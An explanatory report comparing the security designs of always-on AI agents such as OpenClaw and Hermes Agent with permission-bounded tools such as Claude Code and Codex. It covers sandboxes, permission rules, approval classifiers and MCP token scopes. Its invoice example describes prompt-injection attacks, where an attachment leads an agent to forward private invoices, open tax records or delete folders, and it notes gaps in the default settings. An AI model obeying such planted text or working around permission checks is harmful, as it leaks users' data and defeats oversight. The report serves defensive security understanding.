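# Always-on AI agents and permission-bounded tool use: how their security designs compare

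## What are the two designs being compared?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software, called the harness, carries them out. The model only produces text, so to open a file or send a message, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, defines an autonomous agent as one that keeps state between interactions, plans in several steps, uses outside tools and can act without a person approving each step.

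An always-on agent keeps running between requests, saves its state to disk and can start work without being asked. It typically has access to files, a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser, accounts and messaging apps. In permission-bounded tool use, a model proposes tool calls and separate software applies set rules to decide which ones may run. The two terms describe different aspects of a system, how the agent runs and how the system checks it, so one system can be both.

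In this report's running example, an email arrives with an invoice attached, and the user wants an agent to file the invoice and answer the sender. An always-on agent could notice the email, open the attachment, save it in the accounts folder and reply before the user wakes up. Under permission-bounded tool use, the model would propose each step and the harness would check it. The harness's rules might let the model read the email and write to one folder, but hold the reply until the user has seen it.

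### Four properties, and where three products stand

Four properties separate the two designs. Each one is a matter of degree, and the table gives the two ends.

| Property | Always-on end | Permission-bounded end |
|---|---|---|
| How long the agent runs | Continuously, as a background service | For one session that a user starts |
| What access it holds by default | Everything the user's account can reach | One folder and a short list of tools |
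| Who can send it input | Anyone who can message the user or the agent, at any hour | The user, plus the files and pages that the task needs |
| What decides whether an action runs | The model, since a tool call runs as soon as the model writes it | Rules in separate software, often with a person to rule on exceptions |

Real systems fall at different points between these ends. Three examples are OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through chat apps; Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent; and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

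OpenClaw is the newest of the three. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a trademark complaint. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw a few days later. Li and colleagues count 60,000 new stars (users' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) within four days of the last renaming, and 250,829 in total by March 3, which made it the most-starred software project on the site. Stars measure interest better than use, but the same paper also reports more than 3 million monthly users by late April. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced a non-profit foundation to oversee the project. In March the Chinese government moved to restrict OpenClaw's use in state agencies and banks, citing security. Version 2.0 came out on August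 30, 2026, with quicker installation, a redesigned interface and sessions that several people can share.

The easiest difference to observe is how long the agents run. OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a long-running process that connects messaging channels, the model, tools and stored state. A tutorial from the programming-education site freeCodeCamp describes how the gateway runs as a system service on Linux or macOS, like printing or backup software. Claude Code and Codex normally start when a user opens a session in a terminal or code editor. The difference has narrowed, however. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic recommends auto mode for large tasks that users leave running for hours, and Claude Code also has cloud sessions that a scheduler starts.

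The products differ more in default access. OpenClaw's tools run with the full privileges of the account that started the gateway, which Li and colleagues note is typically the user's main login. OpenClaw has a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and networks a process can reach, but it is off by default, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. Codex runs the commands that the model writes in a sandbox by default, with no network access and permission to write only in the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, explains how this works on macOS, Linux and Windows in *Inside the Codex sandbox*. Claude Code's permission mode determines whether an action runs, and a separate sandbox limits what shell commands can reach once they run.

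OpenClaw limits who can message its agent more strictly than its reputation suggests. OpenClaw's *Security* lists the defaults for an ordinary installation: the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message, and the agent takes part only in group chats on an approved list. Container installations and a few workplace chat channels are more open. These checks do not keep strangers' words from reaching the model, because the agent may read a stranger's email or a web page during a task the user authorised. Claude Code and Codex have the same exposure through the code, documents and pages they read. Codex reduces it somewhat because by default its web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, though OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

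The remaining property, and the most important for security, is what decides whether an action runs. By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands on the user's machine without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", on the assumption that one trusted person operates the gateway. Codex may edit files and run commands freely inside its sandbox, but it must ask the user before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network.

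According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies any rule that allows the action, forbids it or requires asking the user. Next, it allows read-only actions and edits in the working directory. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the action is safe and within the user's request. Until August 2026, a person decided most of these remaining cases. Anthropic made the classifier the default on August 14 for its Pro, Max and Team plans, and later for interactive sessions on every plan. Claude Code now only partly fits the definition of permission-bounded tool use, because the classifier, rather than a written rule, decides some tool calls.

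By default, Codex is the closest of the three to the permission-bounded design, and Claude Code is slightly further from it. OpenClaw is close to the always-on design in every property except who may address it. For example, OpenClaw can send the invoice reply immediately if it has access to a messaging tool. Claude Code, if connected to a mailbox, would normally submit the reply to the classifier first. Codex can ask the user before sending if the mail connector declares that sending has side effects.

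Users can change each product's default security settings substantially. Claude Code and Codex both have a mode that switches off nearly all checks, and Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in it. OpenClaw users can add checks by choosing a mode in which a reviewing model may approve one low-risk command at a time and otherwise leaves the decision to a person, although its developers have chosen not to make that mode the default yet. In November 2026 OpenAI described how it runs always-on agents like OpenClaw under permission limits within the company, using Codex's sandbox, automatic review and a separate identity for each agent.

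### Security ideas that predate agents

Most of the vocabulary for comparing these designs comes from work on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a program should have only the access its task needs. A program that files invoices, for instance, should be able to write only to the invoice folder.

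Ordinary desktop software often breaks this principle through ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of the account it runs under. A shopping-list program, for example, can often open the user's tax returns. People accept this because the program has no code for reading tax returns. An agent with a shell isn't limited to a fixed set of functions, so its model can generate a command for anything the account is allowed to do.

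In an earlier version of OpenClaw's security documentation, the developers advise users to "start with the smallest access that still works", yet the default described in the same document lets the agent run shell commands without asking for approval. The developers justify this default by saying that the operator is trusted. That is a fair argument about the operator, who could have typed the same commands, but it is weaker when the text the agent reads comes from someone without that access, such as the author of an incoming email.

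Norm Hardy gave that weakness its name in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate access to something and is tricked into using it for someone who doesn't. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory that also held the company's billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. An agent with the invoice is in the same position, because the sender cannot open the user's folders but the agent can, and the computer checks only the agent's account.

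A trust boundary is a point in a system where code, not the model, checks what may cross. For example, when an unknown contact messages OpenClaw, it sends them a pairing code, and the message goes no further until the operator approves the contact. Where designers put these boundaries depends largely on which attacks they expect. OpenClaw puts one around each gateway and trusts everyone inside it, so everyone who can message a tool-using agent has the same authority over its tools. Anyone who needs protection from the other users must run a separate gateway.

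Critics object to the lack of a further boundary inside the gateway. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, argued in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) that nothing enforceable separates web pages, messages and third-party add-ons from the reasoning that triggers powerful tools. It wrote this in January, well before version 2.0. The two sides disagree more about what counts as a flaw than about the facts. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox.

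Blast radius is the most damage that one wrong or hijacked action can do. If an agent can write only to the invoice folder, the user can lose at most that folder, but if it has the whole account, the user can lose everything the account can delete. The idea is useful because it does not depend on how often things go wrong. OpenClaw applies it in advising operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where the agent can act, and finally to "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the consequences. The default settings leave that final step largely to the user.

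### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a message, page or file that a model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. In the invoice example, the attachment might contain a request that the agent forward the user's other invoices to an outside address. A bookkeeper would find the request odd and ignore it, but a model may comply, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

The weakness comes from how a language model processes text. Before each step, the harness assembles one long sequence containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls, including the full text of the email. Labels mark where each part came from. The model uses the whole sequence to compute how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, and the harness turns the resulting text into a reply or a tool call.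 Training teaches the model to give instructions from the user more weight than instructions in an email. But this is a learned tendency, and no separate step checks where a sentence came from before it can affect the output. Li and colleagues describe this as a lack of architectural separation between instructions and data, and consider it an unsolved research problem.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs inserted them into queries. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the query and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data by the same route.

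Better labels would not remove the difficulty entirely, because useful documents contain many requests, and the user wants the agent to act on some of them. An invoice, for example, contains requests to pay by a certain date, quote a reference number and perhaps confirm receipt. Whether a request is legitimate depends on what the user intended, and the agent often cannot determine this from the document's wording.

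Training can still make failures rare. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, an average of 0.09% of injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the permission checks switched off. The testers had tuned the attacks to an older model, so an attacker who adapts to the current models may succeed more often. An attacker can also make many attempts against an always-on agent, because anyone can keep sending it emails.

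### The lethal trifecta

If a model with no tools follows an injected instruction, the user gets a strange answer and little else happens. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison named the combination that makes injection dangerous the "lethal trifecta". Palo Alto Networks lists its three parts as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker's text can reach the model, the model can fetch the private data, and the agent can send that data out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails.

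The invoice task needs all three parts of the trifecta. The mailbox and the accounts folder hold private data, the email is untrusted content, and the reply can send data out. The task is ordinary, which explains why the trifecta is so hard to avoid in a useful assistant. Li and colleagues report that Microsoft's security analysts identified the same combination as a structural property of OpenClaw.

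The example also shows that cutting one of the three takes some care. A rule that lets the agent reply only to the original sender can still leak data, because the sender may be the attacker. Limiting what the agent can read works better here, because an agent that can open only this email has almost nothing to reveal that the sender does not already know.

Willison's account covers data theft, but injection can do other damage. Li and colleagues widen the third condition to include acting on external services, and they list installing software and changing system settings among the consequences. To make an agent delete the invoice folder, an attacker needs only a way to get text into the model's input and an agent with permission to delete.

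## How does an always-on agent work, and what can it reach?

When a message or timer event reaches OpenClaw's gateway, the gateway assembles the model's input. The model then writes tool calls, and the harness runs them. OpenClaw's developers write that agents "deserve more scrutiny than anything you have installed before", because they hold credentials, read mail and run commands on real computers. OpenClaw 2.0 (release 2026.8.1) changed many details, so some accounts from early 2026 are out of date.

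### From a message to a model call

OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and other chat services. On most of them, strangers must go through pairing first. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, a pairing code expires after an hour and each channel holds at most three pending requests. The operator can replace pairing with a fixed list of contacts, open the channel to everyone, or switch direct messages off.

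Pairing controls who can start the agent, but not everything the model reads. If an approved contact quotes a stranger's message in a group chat, the quoted text enters the model's input by default. The operator can turn on a setting that limits quoted text to messages written by approved senders.

Approved messages go to the gateway. Each machine runs one, and the operating system restarts it if it stops. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the desktop app, the command line and the browser app as clients that connect to the gateway. Every client must present a device identity, and the operator must approve each new device, though the gateway can automatically approve one on the same machine. Phones and other computers can connect as "nodes", which let the agent do things such as use their cameras, record their screens and get their location.

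The gateway then builds the model's input from the agent's standing instructions, its skills, the conversation so far and the new message. The standing instructions are in AGENTS.md, a text file in the agent's working folder. digitalknk's *Security Patterns*, a user's guide to OpenClaw, recommends adding rules there against obeying text in emails and web pages. OpenClaw also puts markers around outside text to label it untrusted, and removes strings that some self-hosted models would interpret as the start of another speaker's turn. These measures make injection harder, but the model can still follow instructions in that text. OpenClaw's developers call such written rules "soft guidance only" and leave enforcement to tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and contact lists.

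The gateway sends the input to the model the operator has chosen, using the operator's account with that model's provider. The operator can also hand the whole cycle of model calls and tool calls to a harness from another product. Plugins, which are add-on programs for the gateway, can run the harness from Codex or Claude Code inside OpenClaw, while OpenClaw keeps control of the channels, sessions, policy and stored state. One installation may therefore combine an always-on gateway with a harness from a permission-bounded product, so a product's name does not reliably indicate its security design.

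### What the tools can reach

The shell has the widest reach. A command can run on the gateway's machine, in a sandbox or on a paired node. With the sandbox off, it runs on the gateway's machine under the gateway's account. The file tools can also read and write outside the working folder unless the operator confines them to it. That limit does not apply to shell commands, so the operator has to restrict the shell separately.

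The browser tool controls a real browser, so the agent can use any account logged in to that browser's profile. OpenClaw therefore provides a separate profile for the agent and advises against connecting the user's everyday one. By default, the tool blocks addresses on private networks, such as a home router's settings page.

According to OpenClaw's security page, an agent with the message tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat services. For example, an agent that receives a request on Slack can message someone else on WhatsApp. Operators who want replies to stay where the request came from must set that restriction themselves.

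OpenClaw places firmer limits on two tools that can change the agent's own setup, one that edits the gateway's settings and one that creates scheduled jobs. According to the May documentation, the agent can use them only for chat requests from the owner. When the agent uses the settings tool, code also limits its edits to a short list of settings, such as the prompt and the choice of model, and blocks any edit to the rules on command approval.

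A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file that gives the agent instructions for new tasks. OpenClaw can load a changed skill the next time the agent runs, without a restart, so the developers advise users to treat skill folders as trusted code. Users can download skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry, which attackers have used to distribute malicious ones. ClawHub shows the results of security scans, but users may be able to install a skill with only a warning while its scan is pending. Plugins have even more access because they run inside the gateway process without a sandbox.

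The agent can also start work without a chat message. A heartbeat wakes it at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention. A cron job runs a task at set times and continues after the conversation that created it has ended. Incoming email can also start a session. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for version 2.0, scheduled work keeps the permission policy of the session that created it. Where the operator requires approval for commands, a recurring job can have standing approval to run one exact command, and the operator can revoke that approval.

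### What stays on disk

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an always-on agent relies on files to carry information between sessions. AGENTS.md holds the standing instructions, and MEMORY.md holds facts the agent has noted. According to Agentic AI, an online guide, memory and skills were plain text files on the user's machine before version 2.0. Users can open and correct such files, but a mistaken or malicious entry will influence later sessions until someone notices it. LumaDock, a hosting company, warns that access tokens can end up in MEMORY.md.

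OpenClaw used to store each session's transcript in its own text file. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the new version keeps transcripts in SQLite, a database format that stores everything in a single file. Old transcripts can remain on disk as archives after the upgrade. A "forget" command removes memories that OpenClaw can trace to a session, but the original transcript and any copies elsewhere remain. Memories the agent has promoted to long-term storage have no expiry date.

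The same folder contains credentials. In February, OpenClaw's *Secrets Management* (2026) introduced references that let a settings file point to a secret stored elsewhere, but it also stated that "Plaintext still works." In May, OpenClaw kept each agent's model keys in one ordinary text file and WhatsApp credentials in another. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the current version stores model logins in each agent's SQLite database and login tokens for some connected services in a shared database, but still keeps WhatsApp credentials in a text file.

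OpenClaw 2.0 added a store for protected credentials, from which the gateway can insert a secret into an outgoing request while the model sees only a placeholder. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register, OpenClaw does not encrypt that store on disk. The project's documentation recommends encrypting the whole disk and restricting file permissions. Disk encryption protects a stolen laptop that is switched off, but not against programs running under the logged-in user's account, including the agent. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that, even with secret references, the agent's file and shell tools can still read a credential if a readable copy remains where the agent can open it.

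### How the defaults changed during 2026

Over the year OpenClaw gained many optional controls, but its defaults for a single user stayed permissive or became more so.

| Default | Early 2026 | Version 2.0 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands on the user's machine | Subject to rules and approvals in January; no approval by mid-April | No approval, unless the operator or the session sets a stricter mode |
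| Sandbox | Off | Off |
| Where model credentials are | A text file for each agent | A SQLite database for each agent |
| Encryption of stored credentials | Left to the user's disk encryption | Left to the user's disk encryption |
| Which sessions an agent can read | Its own and those it starts (May) | Every session on the gateway, if the agent runs outside a sandbox |

The most consequential change is to command approval. In the January 18 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), a command ran on the user's machine only if the policy and a list of permitted commands both allowed it and, where required, the user approved it. If a command needed approval and the approval window was unavailable, OpenClaw refused it by default. An April 17 copy of the same document describes running without prompts as "now the default", and by then the fallback for an unanswered request had also changed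 from refusing the command to allowing it. The optional reviewing mode announced in OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* did not change this default.

The sandbox has been optional throughout. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026), from February, states that tools run on the host machine when the sandbox is off, and the current documentation describes the same behaviour.

Version 2.0 lets the operator give each session one of four permission modes: read-only, guarded, workspace or full. Only administrators can choose full access. The modes don't necessarily make the default stricter, because sessions that existed before the upgrade keep their earlier permissions, and a session without a mode follows the installation's general settings. According to ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), a machine-written summary of a post by the writer Parvez Mohammed, he installed version 2026.9.3 on a Mac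 in September, and its interface displayed "Default (Full Access)".

Several people can now share a session, and labels show who started the work and who is responsible for it. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* describes these labels and the related visibility settings as "usability features, not security boundaries".

Under the current OpenClaw trust model, an agent running outside a sandbox can list, search and read every session on its gateway, including other people's transcripts. Putting one person's session in a sandbox limits what that session can read, but other agents can still read its transcript. The developers regard this as consistent with their rule that one gateway serves one group of people who trust each other. This access may be convenient for such a group, but a company whose payroll and sales staff share a gateway has a confidentiality problem even if nobody attacks it.

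### The invoice, step by step

Suppose a user has connected a mailbox to OpenClaw 2.0 and left the other settings at their defaults. An email with an invoice arrives at 3 a.m. The table lists the authority behind each step and any check performed by code.

| Step | Whose authority | What code checks |
|---|---|---|
| The mail trigger collects the email | The user's mailbox login | Whether the email passes sender authentication |
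| The gateway builds the model's input | The gateway's access to its stored files | Nothing about the meaning of the email, though it adds markers around the text |
| The model reads the email and proposes a tool call | The user's account with the model provider | Whether the account is valid |
| The agent opens the attachment | The user's account on the computer | Whether the agent has the tool, and whether the account may read the file |
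| The agent saves the invoice in the accounts folder | The user's account on the computer | Whether the agent has the tool, and whether the account may write there |
| The agent sends a reply through a mail skill | The user's mail account | Whether the login is valid |
| The gateway records the session | The gateway's access to its stored files | Nothing about whether the record is true |

Every action uses the user's authority, and the checks establish only whether the user's accounts may perform it. If the attachment contained an instruction to open last year's tax return, the computer would let the agent do that too. No code checks whether an action is part of filing an invoice, so that judgement is left entirely to the model.

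OpenClaw's documented setup for email lets the agent do less than in this example. According to OpenClaw's comparison with a rival product, the mail trigger opens a separate session for a "reader" agent, and OpenClaw's instructions give that agent a restricted set of tools. Opening the session does not restrict the tools, so an operator who skips the restriction step gets the behaviour in the table. With the restriction in place, the reader agent can summarise the invoice, but the user or a second agent has to file it and reply.

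### Another always-on agent: Hermes Agent

The rival in that comparison is Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that the New York AI laboratory Nous Research launched in February 2026. It can write new skills and refine them as it uses them. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports that Hermes Agent overtook OpenClaw in how much text models process for its users each day, as measured by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

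Hermes treats email as a conversation. By default it checks that the sender is on an approved list and that the message is authentic, then gives each approved sender a separate conversation with an agent that has the standard tools. An invoice from an unknown supplier would therefore fail the first check, while one from an approved supplier would reach an agent with more tools than OpenClaw's restricted reader, possibly including a shell.

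Hermes also applies more checks to commands by default than OpenClaw does. Fixed rules block some commands, and a reviewing model examines others that the software flags as risky. In scheduled jobs, Hermes refuses any command that would need approval, but it can approve such commands automatically in some other unattended uses. These findings come from OpenClaw's developers, who read Hermes's source code in late August. They have an interest in the outcome, but this finding is more credible because it favors Hermes.

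In its security policy, Nous Research calls the operating system "the only security boundary" against a hostile model and advises anyone who needs strong protection to isolate the whole agent. OpenClaw's developers instead prefer to keep the gateway on a trusted machine and run commands elsewhere, though users have to configure that separation. Neither project sandboxes its plugins.

### The case for the always-on design

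Always-on agents are mainly attractive for work that takes days or crosses several applications. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes a background service that checks files, browses the web, sends messages and writes code on a schedule while its user sleeps. If an invoice lacks a purchase order number, such an agent can ask the supplier for it, send a reminder on Thursday if no answer has come, and file the corrected invoice the following week. An agent that stops when its session ends would need another program to restart it and supply the history. Such programs exist, so the advantage is convenience, which matters a great deal for small recurring chores. The same article describes the single-user design as correct for a person's own machine but a security failure when an organisation adopts it unchanged.

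Privacy is another argument. Trend Micro, a security company that is otherwise wary of OpenClaw, notes that the agent remembers past interactions and keeps data on the user's device. The project sells no hosted service, and by default an installation contacts the OpenClaw Foundation only to check for a new version. However, messages pass through the chat services, and the model's provider receives everything in the model's input, which in the invoice example includes the email and the text of its attachment.

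A user can avoid sending text to a provider by running a model locally. But the models that fit on a home computer are usually small, and OpenClaw's developers warn that smaller models are more likely to follow injected instructions. They advise anyone using a small model to give the agent only read-only tools and run it in a strong sandbox.

OpenClaw's open code makes it possible to check claims like these. The MIT licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. On August 27, 2026, the project's public list held 647 security advisories. The developers rightly caution that this number is not a safety score, because a project that publishes its flaws will look worse than one that hides them. Public code is of limited use, though, if it changes faster than people can review it. TechSpot reports that version 2.0 contained more than 16,000 merged changes from 933 contributors, roughly half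 of all the changes in the project's history. Few users could review that many changes themselves, so in practice they depend on the maintainers and outside researchers.

Users can freely choose the model, so if a provider raises prices, withdraws a model or changes its terms, they can switch and keep their channels, skills and memory. They can also use a stronger model for the agent that reads email and a cheaper one for an agent that only chats. But the project cannot guarantee how well an installation resists prompt injection, because that depends partly on the model its operator chooses.

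## How does permission-bounded tool use work?

Software outside the model can limit an action at three points. The harness can limit it before a tool runs, the operating system while a command runs, and a remote service when a request arrives.

### One tool call from start to finish

Before the model writes anything, the harness gives it a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. To call a tool, the model writes its name and fills in the arguments. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* shows a call to a tool named "search" with one argument, "otters". To file the invoice, the model might name a file-writing tool and give it a path and some contents. The computer has not yet carried out the call.

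The harness then handles the call in four steps:

1. It checks the form of the call. If the tool does not exist or the arguments do not fit the schema, the harness returns an error to the model.
2. It looks for a rule that covers the call. An allow rule lets the call proceed, a deny rule stops it, and an ask rule holds it until a person answers.
3. It runs the tool. The operating system or a remote service may give the tool fewer rights than the user has.
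4. It adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next call or its final answer.

The system returns a refusal to the model in the same way as a tool's result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the model in this mode receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After a mistaken refusal, the model can therefore usually continue the task with one more attempt.

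Anthropic states that "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model." A written instruction such as "never send email without asking", like the rules in OpenClaw's AGENTS.md, only influences what the model proposes. An ask rule on the sending tool applies even if an injected instruction has caused the model to try to send something. But an agent that could freely edit the settings file containing the rule could remove it, so both Claude Code and Codex give their settings folders extra protection against writes.

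### Rules for each tool

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers by how much harm they can do. The table shows what happens to each tier in manual mode, where a person approves actions, and in auto mode, where the classifier does. The table applies when the user has added no rules.

| Action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools, such as those that open and search files in the project | Runs | Runs |
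| Edits to files inside the project folder | Waits for the user | Runs |
| Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, connected services and edits outside the project | Waits for the user | Goes to the classifier |

Anthropic lets edits inside the project skip the classifier because programmers can review them through version control, which records every change to a file and can undo it. This is a good reason for source code but a weaker one for a folder of invoices, which few people keep under version control, so a user who points the agent at one is safer with a backup.

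Users can change these outcomes with their own rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later match is narrower. If a user denies every tool from a mail service and then allows the one that reads messages, the agent still cannot read messages. To let the agent read messages but not send them, the user has to deny only the sending tool. This order is inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from accidentally restoring denied access by adding an allow rule later. When a deny rule covers a whole tool, Claude Code also removes the tool from the model's input, so the model gets no indication that the tool is available.

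Rules can come from several places. An administrator can set rules that employees cannot override, and a denial at any level overrides permission at any other. A project that a user downloads may include its own settings file. Claude Code applies that file's deny and ask rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent, but ignores its allow rules until the user says they trust the folder. Deny rules hold even in the mode that skips nearly all checks. One notable exception involves mods, which are add-ons that run their own code inside Claude Code. If a computer has no administrator-managed settings and the user is not logged in with a Team or Enterprise account, a user-installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

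Rules work best on tools with simple arguments. A file-editing tool takes a path, which the harness can compare with a list. Shell commands are much harder to judge because each one is a small program. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and requires permission for every part, but it still compares text, and there are many ways to start the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that a command rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against reading a certain file covers Claude Code's file tools and the common reading commands it recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on the wording of a command.

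### Limits from the operating system

When a program tries to open a file or make a network connection, the operating system handles the attempt, so it can refuse regardless of how the command is worded. Bolin describes OpenAI's approach with Codex as defence in depth, meaning several independent protections. The first is the model's training. Another is the sandbox, which lets Codex work with the user's existing files and programs within limits the user controls.

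Codex's default sandbox restricts where commands can write and blocks network access, but it lets them read files almost anywhere. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that a command's limits also apply to every program it starts, so a test runner cannot gain access by launching other programs. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists two built-in alternatives to the workspace setting: a read-only profile and one that removes the local sandbox restrictions.

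A separate approval policy determines when Codex asks the user for approval, and OpenAI presents this policy and the sandbox as complementary. Codex continues routine work inside the sandbox, so the user can focus on actions that could affect something outside the workspace.

Users can restrict network access without blocking it entirely. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a proxy now included in Codex, a program on the user's machine that receives outgoing traffic from sandboxed commands and checks it against a policy. OpenAI (2026) published part of the policy it uses for its own staff. Codex may connect to a list of expected domains, such as OpenAI's own and a Microsoft login service, but not to a public text-sharing site. It needs approval for any unfamiliar domain. Administrators set these requirements, and employees cannot override them.

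The three main operating systems offer very different tools for building such a sandbox. macOS includes Seatbelt, and Codex generates a Seatbelt policy file that it can change from one command to the next. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) found that on Linux, Codex used Landlock, a kernel feature, to restrict file access, and seccomp, which blocks chosen requests to the kernel, to cut off the network. By June 2026, Vaughan was describing the file layer on Linux as bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program a restricted view of the file system.

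When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. He rejected three existing Windows features for restricting Codex. AppContainer suits an application whose needs are known in advance, whereas Codex may need any tool that a programmer has installed. Windows Sandbox runs programs on a separate, disposable desktop, away from the user's actual files, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it. Integrity labels would have opened the workspace to every low-trust program on the computer as well as to Codex.

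Wiesen's first prototype handled files well. It created an artificial identity for the sandbox, gave that identity permission to write in the workspace, and had Windows check both the user's rights and the sandbox's before each write. The folders inside the workspace that held version history and Codex's own settings stayed read-only. The network limits were much weaker. The prototype gave common tools settings that made their connections fail, but a program could ignore those settings, and Wiesen considered that too risky for the final design.

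In the final version, Codex creates two extra Windows accounts and runs commands under one of them. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the account for offline work. The firewall could not single out the agent's commands when they ran under the user's own account. Always-on agents have the same problem with ambient authority. Installation is more complicated with this design and requires administrator rights.

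Claude Code's sandbox has similar limits, but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* states that the sandbox is off by default and that on Windows it works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux. Once on, it restricts writing to the working folder and a few other places, and it sends network traffic through a proxy whose list of permitted domains starts empty. Commands can still read most files on the machine, including those that hold login keys, unless the user forbids it.

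This sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file and web tools follow the permission rules instead, and local programs that connect Claude Code to other services run with the user's full access. By default, Claude Code depends on rules and the classifier, with no operating-system limit behind them. This differs significantly from Codex, and it matters most if the classifier makes a mistake.

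### Access to remote services

A sandbox on the user's computer cannot control what happens inside a mail provider's system. If the harness holds a login that can read, send and delete mail, the provider will accept all three kinds of request, so the login has to be limited.

Many agents connect to such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to AI applications. An MCP server offers tools, such as mailbox search, and an MCP client inside the harness calls them. MCP handles permissions with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The program receives an access token, a string it sends with each request. The token carries scopes, named permissions such as "read files" or "write files".

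Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (July 28, 2026) describes how a client obtains a token. The client first sends a request without one. The server refuses with the status code 401 and indicates where the client can apply for access and, ideally, which scopes it needs. The client then opens the user's browser at an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. After the user signs in and approves the request, the client receives a token and resends its original request with the token attached. The client handles this step itself, so the model never needs access to the token. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, describes each grant as a loan of authority rather than a transfer.

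Much of the specification is about preventing a token from working on a server it wasn't meant for. When the client requests a token, it must name the server where it will use the token. That server must check that each token it receives was meant for it, and must neither accept nor pass on any other. These rules address the confused deputy problem, since a server that accepted any valid token could act with rights the user had granted for another purpose. Under a related rule in the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026), the client may use its own credentials only with the authorization server that issued them.

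A client that later needs more access has to request a new token, a procedure known as step-up authorization. If it tries to write with a token that only allows reading, the server should respond with the status code 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then request a token that covers the old scopes as well as the new one, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. As a result, an agent's access tends to grow during a long task. The specification has no step in which the client gives up a scope it no longer needs.

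The protection also depends on choices that the specification leaves open. Authorization is optional, and a server that runs as a local program gets its credentials from its environment instead of through this procedure. Clients "should" request only the scopes they need, which is weaker than "must" in a technical standard. Most importantly, each service decides how finely to divide its scopes. If a mail provider's only scope for reading mail covers the entire mailbox, an agent that needs a single invoice can read all the mail in it. A token works equally well for a request that the user wanted and one that an attacker planted, so a permitted tool can still leak data.

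### The invoice under these limits

Suppose the user starts Codex in the accounts folder with the default sandbox. The mailbox is connected through a remote MCP server, and the connector labels sending mail as having side effects, so Codex asks the user before sending any. The user has not yet given the agent access to the mailbox.

| Step | What limits it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | The token's scopes | The server refuses until the user signs in and grants permission to read mail |
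| Extract the text of the attachment | The sandbox | The command runs without network access |
| Save the invoice in the accounts folder | The sandbox's writable folders | The command runs without a question |
| Save a copy in a shared folder elsewhere | The sandbox's writable folders | Codex has to ask the user |
| Download a missing page from the supplier's website | The sandbox's network limits | Codex has to ask the user |
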